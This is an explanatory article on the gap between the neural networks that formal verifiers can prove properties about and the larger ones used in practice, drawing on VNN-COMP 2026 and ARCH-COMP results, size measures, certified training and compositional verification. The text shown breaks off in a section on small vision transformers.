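# The gap between the neural networks that verification tools can handle and those that run in deployed systems

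## What a neural network verifier proves and how size is counted

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated rule for every input in some range. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the speed and heading of an aircraft, and processes them in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer gives the answer. Training sets the weights and biases, so no engineer writes down the rules that the network follows. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a barely visible change to an image can change a classifier's answer. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because even a small range contains far more inputs than anyone can try.

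A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given set makes a network violate a given property. Verifiers can do this only for networks up to some size. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) write in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that open problems still prevent these methods from being used on the very large networks in many real applications. The size of this gap depends a good deal on how network size is counted, which is hard to understand without some idea of what a verifier does.

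### Specifications, answers and trust

A verifier takes a network and a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines the task formally as deciding, for a network F, an input set X and a property P, whether P(F, z) holds for all z in X. The most common specification is local robustness. For example, the label of a photograph must stay the same when each pixel value changes by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other specifications come from engineering, such as the rule that an aircraft collision avoidance network, of which ACAS Xu is the standard example, must report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

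The verifier may prove the property, meaning that no input in the set breaks it. It may falsify the property by finding a counterexample, an input in the set that does break it, which anyone can check by running the network once. Or it may run out of time or memory and leave the instance unsolved, in which case the property may or may not hold. Competition reports use terms from logic, labeling proved instances "unsat" and falsified ones "sat". This is because the solver receives a formula that describes a counterexample, and a proof shows that the formula has no solution.

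An instance counts as "solved" whether the verifier finds a proof or a counterexample. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, with 100 images for each. On 2,500 instances from ReLU classifiers of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), three tools running on graphics cards together solved 2,364. Of these answers, 2,262 were counterexamples and only 102 were proofs, so the tools worked well but mostly showed that these networks were not robust.

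A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer, given enough time and memory. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes answer "unknown" however long they run. Some tools are unsound. One entrant in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, samples the input set and reports a proof if the sampled outputs stay within the required limit. Its developer describes those results as high-confidence but unsound.

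A verification algorithm that is sound on paper can also have an unsound implementation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists one wrong answer or missing counterexample for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Rounding can cause subtler errors. Many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, and the two can give different results near the boundary of a property.

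### A worked example

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The specification lets x range from −1 to 1 and requires y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this range, so the property is true. A verifier must prove this using mechanical steps that would also work on a network with a million neurons.

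Interval arithmetic is the step that takes the least computation. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, and since 2 is above 1.5, the proof attempt fails. The bound of 2 is not a counterexample, because no input gives y = 2. Reaching 2 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the second. Both neurons read the same x, but interval arithmetic does not account for that.

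One fix is to split the input range at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so this proves that y stays below 1.5.

The other repair needs no cut. Replace the bent ReLU curve with a straight line that never drops below it. Between −1 and 1, the line through the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) does this:

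ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. Because the line is a function of x, the verifier can account for one neuron's output rising as the other's falls. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the general rule. If a neuron's input can lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 that the verifier may tune.

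The straight lines happened to be enough for this network, but they are not enough for y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with the same range for x. The true maximum is now 0.5. Because the second neuron is subtracted, the verifier needs a line below it, and the best available slope, α = 1/2, yields only y ≤ 0.75, so the relaxation cannot prove the true property y ≤ 0.6. Splitting the range at x = 0 lets the verifier prove it. On the left, both neurons output 0. On the right, the first neuron equals x, and the slope α = 1 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

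Nearly every strong verifier combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation passes lower and upper limits (intervals or sloping lines) through the network layer by layer, ending with limits that enclose all possible outputs. Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, discards those shown to satisfy the property, and splits the rest again.

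Results from VNN-COMP 2026 give a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, an entrant that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551 instances, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, solved 3,164. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics card and its author deliberately kept it minimal.

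### Why the number of cases explodes

A ReLU neuron is stable if its bounds show that it stays on, or stays off, over the whole input set. A stable neuron adds no extra cases for the verifier to check because it behaves linearly over that set. An unstable neuron may be on for some inputs and off for others. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron to one state, the network is linear and ordinary linear programming can settle that case. With two states per neuron, k unstable neurons can give up to 2^k cases. That is 1,024 cases for ten neurons, about a billion for thirty, and about 2 × 10^90 for three hundred.

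A verifier may not have to check every combination. The first toy network has two unstable neurons and so four possible combinations, but both neurons can't be on at once, and both are off only at the single point x = 0, which leaves two cases that matter. Good bounds also let a verifier rule out a whole group of cases at once, which is why so much research goes into tightening the bounds on neurons in the middle of the network. *Clip-and-Verify (2025)* notes that each neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of cases, so stabilising ten of them divides it by 1,024.

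Can some cleverer method avoid the explosion altogether? Probably not in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none exists is the mirror image of it.) Their proof turns 3-SAT, the classic puzzle of setting true/false variables so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term, into a network. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For each clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, build

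1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which equals 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all clauses and ask whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. It can exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

An input can take any value from 0 to 1, but the puzzle allows only 0 and 1, so the proof must still rule out the values in between. The gadget that Katz and colleagues published for this step is too weak, since it allows x = 1/2. A shifted copy of the toy network, ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x), fixes this because it equals 1/2 only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the specification can require that value. The theorem therefore still holds, and the whole construction fits in a single hidden layer.

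If a problem is NP-complete, no fast method solves every case unless P = NP, which is still an open question. NP-completeness does not establish how slow the hard cases must be. To estimate that, theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that checking a ReLU network's linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method.

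In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and at Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a version formalised in the proof checker Lean. Exponential lower bounds for verification that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported by it, but the NP-completeness proof is unaffected because it did not use the hypothesis.

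OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH has not made any verifier faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer. A slightly weaker lower bound may well survive. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, rely instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict, and give a rule for converting old lower bounds. The construction above uses one ReLU per clause and two per variable, all of them unstable. Under their rule, if the hypothesis is true, no verifier can reduce the worst case for k unstable neurons to 2^(k^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, so the worst case remains infeasible for large k.

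### Measures of size

People usually measure a neural network's size by its number of parameters. For a verifier, this is one of several measures, and it is often misleading.

| Measure | What it counts | What it does to the verifier's work |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Trained weights and biases | Drives the time and memory for each round of bounds |
| Neurons | Units that apply a non-linear function | Caps the number of unstable neurons |
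| Unstable neurons | Neurons that may be on or off within the input set | Sets the number of cases, up to 2^k |
| Input dimension | Input values that the specification lets vary | Decides whether cutting up the input set is practical |
| Depth | Layers between input and output | Lets looseness in the bounds build up |
| Type of operation | ReLU, max pooling, softmax and so on | Affects how tight the bounds are, and whether a tool accepts the network at all |

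Unstable neurons and parameters account for most of the difficulty of verification, but they affect running time differently. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift (2026)* gives a complete verifier's running time in the worst case as on the order of 2^s × K × M, where s is the number of unstable neurons, K is the number of passes through the network for each set of bounds, and M is the number of weights. A network with ten times the weights takes roughly ten times as long per case, which a bigger computer can make up for, while ten more unstable neurons can mean a thousand times as many cases.

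Which neurons are unstable depends on the specification as well as the network, so a verifier can handle a network easily for one input and fail on the same network for another. For a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each network, the tool settled some images within 10 seconds and could not settle others in the full 1,000, although the parameter count and the permitted change to the pixels were the same for every image.

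Input dimension matters because a verifier can split inputs instead of neurons. With two or three varying inputs, it can divide the input set into boxes small enough for plain bounds to suffice, however many neurons the network has. With thousands of pixels, it would need too many boxes, and splitting neurons is likely to work better. Froese and colleagues cite a ceiling of about n^((ℓ−1)d) on the number of linear pieces in a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer. For n = 1,000, ℓ = 2 and d = 2, the ceiling is about a million pieces, few enough to list. For the 3,072 input values of a small colour photograph, the formula gives 10^9216. The other ceiling, 2^1000, is then lower, but both are far too high for listing the pieces to be practical.

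So a parameter count should be reported with the input dimension. The competition's largest two-level lattice network, an architecture from control engineering, has 67 million parameters and two inputs. The network in its Collins Aerospace benchmark has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs that may vary. The first has 37 times as many parameters, the second has 600,000 times as many inputs, and there is no sensible way to average these ratios into one measure of size.

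Neuron counts can also differ greatly from parameter counts. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so a network with relatively few parameters can have a great many neurons. Depth makes verification harder because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide and widens them further, much as errors grow when a verifier follows a controller through many control steps.

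König found that the tools that ran on graphics cards solved 2,308 of 2,500 instances on ReLU classifiers of handwritten digits, but only 128 of 400 when the networks also contained max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Only one of the tools that ran on ordinary processors accepted networks with max pooling, and it solved 5 of the 400 instances. These networks may differ from the others in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole drop.

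### The two competitions

Much of the evidence on what verifiers can handle comes from two yearly events that work quite differently. In VNN-COMP, verifiers check networks in isolation. Each instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally total at most six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The image benchmark cifar100 has 200 instances and a total limit of 5.6 hours, or about 100 seconds per image.

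Each tool's developers choose one of three equally priced Amazon cloud machines to run it on. The largest graphics card available has 24 GB of memory, and one of the machines has 64 processor cores but no graphics card. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150, which discourages guessing. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

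A tool that fails to solve an instance in VNN-COMP has had only minutes on one machine, while a company making a safety case could spend weeks on it. But developers see the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them. König contrasts this with a practitioner who uses a tool as it comes. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future editions of the competition.

ARCH-COMP AINNCS is the category for artificial intelligence and neural network control systems in a friendly competition on verifying physical systems. Its tools check the closed loop, meaning the network together with the machine it controls. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked through 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The competition does not rank them. Sasaki and colleagues say the aim is to show the range of existing solutions, and acknowledge that the choice of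 benchmarks may suit some tools better than others. The tools also do not always solve the same problem, because immrax treats the controller as acting continuously, while the benchmarks have it act at fixed intervals.

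## Image classifiers from 2.5 million to 138 million parameters

At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left a fifth of the instances unsolved on two classifiers with fewer than 4 million. VGG-16 sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The smaller classifiers are residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its result to the block's own input. The specifications and time limits explain most of the difference in results.

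### The residual networks

The team that develops α,β-CROWN proposed the ResNet benchmarks. Two of the networks sort the small colour photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes and have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The larger has 19 convolutional and two fully connected layers. Its proposers call it almost identical to the standard ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, so this version must be much narrower. Another network, with 3.6 million parameters, sorts TinyImageNet photographs into 200 classes. The specifications are local robustness properties with 3,072 varying inputs for CIFAR-100 and 9,408 for TinyImageNet. (The second figure is a 56 by 56 image in three colours, so the network apparently reads a crop of the 64 by 64 originals.)

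On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the 200 instances, proving 127 and falsifying 33. On TinyImageNet, the best tool was Vibecheck, which solved 89% of the 200 instances, proving 139 and falsifying 39. It solved one more than α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and it finished second overall in the competition. Among the other tools, NeuralSAT solved about 68% on each benchmark, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, solved just under 60% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on TinyImageNet.

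Before submitting the benchmarks, the proposers discarded every image that CROWN, a bound propagation method without splitting, could already verify, so these percentages exclude the easy proofs. They kept a small proportion of images with known counterexamples, about 18% on CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools. α,β-CROWN could therefore settle more than 80% of all test images, though the exact share can't be calculated because Ladner and colleagues do not report how many images were discarded. SuperSimple, the entrant that never splits, found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet but completed no proof on either. Its lack of a graphics card may have contributed, but the discarding of easy images probably explains most of this result.

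Other choices made the benchmarks easier. The proposers used CROWN while training the networks, which pushes the weights towards values that make CROWN's bounds tight. When they reused the CIFAR-100 benchmark from the 2022 competition, they kept only two of its four networks to reduce complexity.

Each instance had a limit of 100 seconds. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample in about a second and completed a proof in 20 to 40 seconds. A longer limit would settle some of the 40 CIFAR-100 and 22 TinyImageNet instances that the best tool left open, but it might not settle many, because in the worst case a tool can split only three more neurons in ten times as much time.

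### VGG-16

Bak proposed the VGG-16 benchmark in 2022 to scale up the networks that verifiers analyse. Its 18 instances all use the same network. Bak randomly chose the images and which pixels to change, and the changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Five other entrants (ACT, nnenum, NNV, n2v and SuperSimple) listed VGG-16 among their benchmarks but solved none of the instances.

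| | CIFAR-100 ResNets | TinyImageNet ResNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 3.6 million | 138 million |
| Layers with weights | 19 and 21 | 19 | 16 |
| Inputs that may vary | 3,072 | 9,408 | One pixel to all 150,528 values |
| Instances | 200 | 200 | 18 |
| Proved by the best tool | 127 | 139 | 18 |
| Falsified by the best tool | 33 | 39 | 0 |
| Unsolved by the best tool | 40 | 22 | 0 |
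| Average time limit | 100 seconds | 100 seconds | 1,200 seconds |

On VGG-16, α,β-CROWN finished 15 of its 18 proofs in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took 1,051, 1,102 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 1,200. Vibecheck proved one of those three, in 1,059 seconds, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none. With the 100-second limit used for the ResNets, α,β-CROWN would have solved 15 of the 18, or 83%, about the same as its rate on CIFAR-100.

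The three slow instances probably let many pixels change, though the available descriptions don't confirm this. Bak describes only the two extremes, in which one pixel or all of them can change. The competition report doesn't give the number of instances of each kind, the sizes of the permitted changes or the numbers of unstable neurons. The evidence comes from the solving times. α,β-CROWN took between 9.1 and 9.4 seconds on nine of the 15 quick proofs, and Vibecheck took 35 or 36 seconds on nearly all of them. Such constant times suggest that the tools mostly loaded the network and computed a round of bounds, with hardly any splitting, which fits specifications in which few pixels change.

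If so, the permitted changes in those three are probably very small. An ImageNet classifier with ordinary training usually gives a different answer when an attacker shifts every pixel by one or two steps on the 0 to 255 scale. If Bak used ordinary VGG-16 weights, a proof that lets every pixel change is possible only for shifts far too small to see.

The competition's hardware did not improve between 2024 and 2026. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) list the same three machines as the 2026 report. PyRAT ran without a graphics card in 2024 and 2025 and with one in 2026. NeuralSAT's developers list the same version of their code in 2025 and 2026. If that listing is right, NeuralSAT could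 already prove 15 of the 18 VGG-16 instances in 2025, and any progress since then has been on the remaining three.

### Where VGG-16's parameters and neurons sit

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman published the VGG-16 design in 2014, and the size of each part follows from it by arithmetic.

| Part of VGG-16 | Parameters | Share of parameters | ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 (2 layers) | 38,720 | 0.03% | 6,422,528 |
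| Convolutional block 2 (2 layers) | 221,440 | 0.2% | 3,211,264 |
| Convolutional block 3 (3 layers) | 1,475,328 | 1.1% | 2,408,448 |
| Convolutional block 4 (3 layers) | 5,899,776 | 4.3% | 1,204,224 |
| Convolutional block 5 (3 layers) | 7,079,424 | 5.1% | 301,056 |
| First fully connected layer | 102,764,544 | 74.3% | 4,096 |
| Last two fully connected layers | 20,878,312 | 15.1% | 4,096 |
| Total | 138,357,544 | 100% | 13,555,712 |

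Three quarters of the parameters belong to one fully connected layer, which links the 25,088 outputs of the last convolutional block to 4,096 neurons. For a verifier, this layer is one large matrix multiplication followed by at most 4,096 unstable neurons. The first two layers of the network, by contrast, have 0.03% of the parameters and nearly half of the neurons. At four bytes each, all 138 million parameters fit in 0.55 GB, a small part of the memory on a 24 GB card.

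VGG-16, with its 13.6 million ReLU neurons, would be much harder to verify if many of them were unstable, but very few can be when only one pixel may change. The network's convolutional filters are 3 pixels wide, so a changed pixel affects a 3 by 3 patch in the first layer and a 5 by 5 patch in the second. With 64 filters in each layer, that is 576 neurons in the first and 1,600 in the second, out of 3.2 million in each. As pooling layers shrink the image, the patch covers a larger share of it, and by the last convolutional layer it can cover 13 of the 14 positions in each direction. The total over all layers is at most about 419,000 neurons, or 3% of the network. The verifier can compute the fixed values of all the other neurons by running the network once. Many of the neurons that the pixel can affect also stay on or off whatever its value, because a single pixel has little effect deep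 in the network.

VGG-16 also has five max-pooling layers, which most of the tools in König's tests could not handle. When only a few pixels change, most pooling patches contain four fixed values, so their maximum is a constant. If only one or three input values vary, the verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons.

Verification needs far more memory when every pixel may vary. Suppose a verifier stores one linear bound for each of the 100,352 neurons in the last convolutional layer, with a coefficient for each input value that may vary. If one value varies, the coefficients take 0.4 MB. If all 150,528 vary, they take about 60 GB, more than twice the memory of the largest card in the competition, so the verifier has to work in batches or use looser bounds. That would explain why some proofs take 18 minutes instead of 9 seconds.

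### Networks that are large only in parameters

The two-level lattice networks in VNN-COMP are a more extreme case, with up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. Such a network computes

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in S_j of (a_i·x + b_i) )

The network evaluates several linear functions of the input, takes the smallest value within each selector set S_j, and returns the largest of those minima. The biggest networks in the benchmark have 64 linear functions and 64 selector sets. With two inputs, each linear function needs three numbers, so the network is defined by 192 trained numbers and a table of 4,096 yes-or-no entries showing which functions belong to each set.

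The other parameters are padding. A lattice network naturally has many parallel computation paths, but most verifiers accept only a plain stack of fully connected layers, according to James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, who proposed the benchmark. He therefore combined the paths into one such stack, whose weight matrices are mostly zeros.

Both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the specification compares the output with a random number. Five tools solved all 32 instances, of which 20 were true and 12 false. α,β-CROWN needed about 7.5 seconds for proofs on the largest networks. One of the five, SobolBox, only samples the input set, so its 20 "unsat" answers are not proofs. All of them were right, because dense sampling in two dimensions is unlikely to miss a counterexample. Some verifiers still had trouble with the size of the networks. NNV proved 8 of the 20 true properties,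 nnenum proved 3 and n2v proved none.

The NN4Sys benchmark contains networks used inside computer systems, with up to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varying inputs. Some of them are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original learned index is a tree of small networks, where the first network's prediction decides which one runs next. Verifiers handle that switch badly or not at all, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. Some of the size in this benchmark therefore comes from making the system verifiable. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys instances, Vibecheck 184 and n2v 37. The competition's image-generating cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, about as many as the biggest lattice networks, and five varying inputs.

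### Training a network so that it can be verified

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. Adversarial training searches for a small change to each image that increases the loss, then trains on the changed image. The search can miss the worst change, so good results against it do not prove that the network withstands every permitted change. Certified training uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the loss over all permitted changes, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit.

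Interval arithmetic is the usual choice because it is fast enough to repeat at every training step, but its loose limits affect what the network learns. In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2, although y never exceeds 1. Training could lower that limit to 1.5 by scaling the network's output by a factor of 0.75. The original network already satisfied y ≤ 1.5, so the change would add no safety and would make the network worse at computing the absolute value. The same effect lowers accuracy in real classifiers. Methods such as MTL-IBP lose less accuracy by training on a weighted mix of the adversarial loss and the interval limit.

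Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train six classifiers for a new VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, "challenging certified training". They use a standard and a wider version of CNN-7, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. The usual CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 has about 17 million parameters, nearly all in the first fully connected layer, much as in VGG-16. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest value it could reach with unlimited computing time.

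| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit on certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
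| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Networks trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 lose roughly ten percentage points of accuracy, and those trained for 8/255 lose more than thirty. Even with that loss, α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only about a third of the images at 8/255. A company that wanted a certified perception network would have to accept many more mistakes on ordinary images.

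At 2/255, the wider network has higher standard accuracy than the standard network (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). This is weak evidence that the wider network is less robust, because its lower certified accuracy comes from timeouts. α,β-CROWN could not settle 1,433 images in time for the wider network, against 658 for the standard one, and some or all of those images may well be robust. The tool found counterexamples for about the same share of the test set in both networks, 10.8% for the wider one and 10.9% for the standard one. These shares are calculated by subtracting the certified images and the timeouts from the correctly classified images.

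Width doesn't always have this effect. At 8/255 the two networks have almost the same timeout rate and similar certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet the wider network has more timeouts but still has slightly higher certified accuracy.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using almost 35 days of computing without a result. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can verify the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing. For the benchmark, he sampled ten images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. α,β-CROWN had taken under 100 seconds on 24 of the 60 instances and between 100 and 1,000 seconds on 18, and had timed out on the other 18.

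With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances (27 proofs and 11 counterexamples), Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. If α,β-CROWN again solved all 24 quick instances, it solved only 14 of the 36 harder ones. It came first even though Kaulen chose the instances by how difficult they were for α,β-CROWN, which put it at a disadvantage.

### Cutting a deep network into parts

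Certified training helps only those who can retrain the network. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) keep the network unchanged and divide the proof into parts to reduce memory use. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on a series of increasingly deep ResNets for CIFAR-10, with ten robustness properties per network, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Both tools verified all the properties for networks with up to nine residual blocks and ran out of memory on anything deeper.

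Their framework, CoVeNN, uses assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from software verification. It cuts the network into consecutive parts and looks for a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each value that passes from one part to the next. If the first part always produces values inside the box, and the second part satisfies the property for every point in the box, then the whole network satisfies the property. An existing verifier checks each part separately and needs memory for only that part. CoVeNN tries to cut late in the network, where few values pass from one part to the next, and to make each part as large as the verifier can handle.

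The difficulty is finding a good box. One that is too wide makes the second proof fail, and one that is too narrow is false, because the first part can produce values outside it. Duong and colleagues illustrate the search with a small network in two parts, where two values, p and q, pass between them:

1. Plain bound propagation gives a box that is certainly valid, with p between −5 and 5 and q between −10 and 10. The second part fails the property somewhere in this box.
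2. CoVeNN runs the first part on sample inputs and sees p between −2 and 2 and q between −4 and 4. Some inputs that it did not sample may go beyond these limits.
3. It tries a box in between, with p between −3 and 3 and q between −5 and 5, and asks the verifier to prove it for the first part.
4. The verifier cannot prove p ≥ −3, but its bounds do show that p is never more than 1 below −3. That proves p ≥ −4.
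5. The same correction on the other sides gives p between −4 and 4 and q between −7 and 7. This box is valid, and the second part satisfies the property everywhere in it, which completes the proof.

If an attempt fails, CoVeNN uses the verifier's bounds to determine how far to loosen the guess. It can repeat the process for several rounds, tightening the boxes throughout the network.

A box, like interval arithmetic, does not record how the values vary together, so it can contain combinations that no real input produces. A violation in the second part may not correspond to any real counterexample. CoVeNN therefore reports only a proof or "unknown".

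Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 specifications each. Four were ResNets and three were variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The smallest had 10,000 parameters, 43,000 neurons and 20 layers. The largest, a ResNet with 36 residual blocks, had 706,000 parameters, about a million neurons and 110 layers. Existing verifiers proved 14 of the 140 specifications, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT often ran out of memory. CoVeNN proved 45 using only its initial boxes, and 95 when it refined them with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier. Tightening the boxes therefore added 50 proofs that saving memory alone did not achieve.

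The largest of these ResNets has about a two-hundredth of VGG-16's parameters, and its weights take up less than 3 MB. It has five times as many layers as the deepest ResNet in the VNN-COMP benchmarks, and more neurons than parameters. CoVeNN therefore extends verification to deeper networks, but the experiments do not cover networks with many millions of parameters. Of the 140 specifications, 45 remain unproven, and some of those may be false, since CoVeNN cannot disprove a specification.

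## Transformers, object detectors and camera motion in the competition

The classifiers described so far give one label to a whole photograph. A camera system in a car or robot has to find several objects in each image and cope with its own movement, and such systems increasingly use transformers, the type of network behind language models. VNN-COMP 2026 had benchmarks for object detection, camera motion and transformers, though most contain small or heavily restricted versions of what a product would run. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which solved more instances than any other tool in the competition.

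| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO object detector | No reliable figure | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB traffic-sign detector | 100,000 | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| MetaRoom camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
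| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| smart-turn multimodal | Not given | Not given | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

### Vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention, which several "heads" carry out in parallel. ViT-Base, a standard design, has 86 million parameters, 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 196 patches per image.

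The α,β-CROWN team built two much smaller models for the competition, each with less than a thousandth of ViT-Base's parameters. One has two layers and splits a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image into four patches, each 16 pixels wide. The other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads per layer.

The number of attention scores shrinks even more. Each head computes a score for every ordered pair of tokens. ViT-Base has 144 heads and 197 tokens, including the extra token that transformers usually add to collect the result, so it computes 197 × 197 × 144 scores, or 5.6 million. The two-layer model computes 150 and the three-layer model 2,601.

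The small models classify 59.78% and 62.21% of test images correctly, while a full-size vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection gets more than 98% on the same dataset. Some of this gap in accuracy comes from the models' small size and some from training for robustness. The proposers trained both models on adversarial images and added a small interval-bound term to the training loss for one of them.

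The specifications let each pixel value change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The proposers attacked each test image with a search of 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and discarded the images on which the attack succeeded. They also discarded images that a CROWN-style method could easily verify without splitting. They then drew 100 of the remaining images per model and set a limit of 100 seconds per image.

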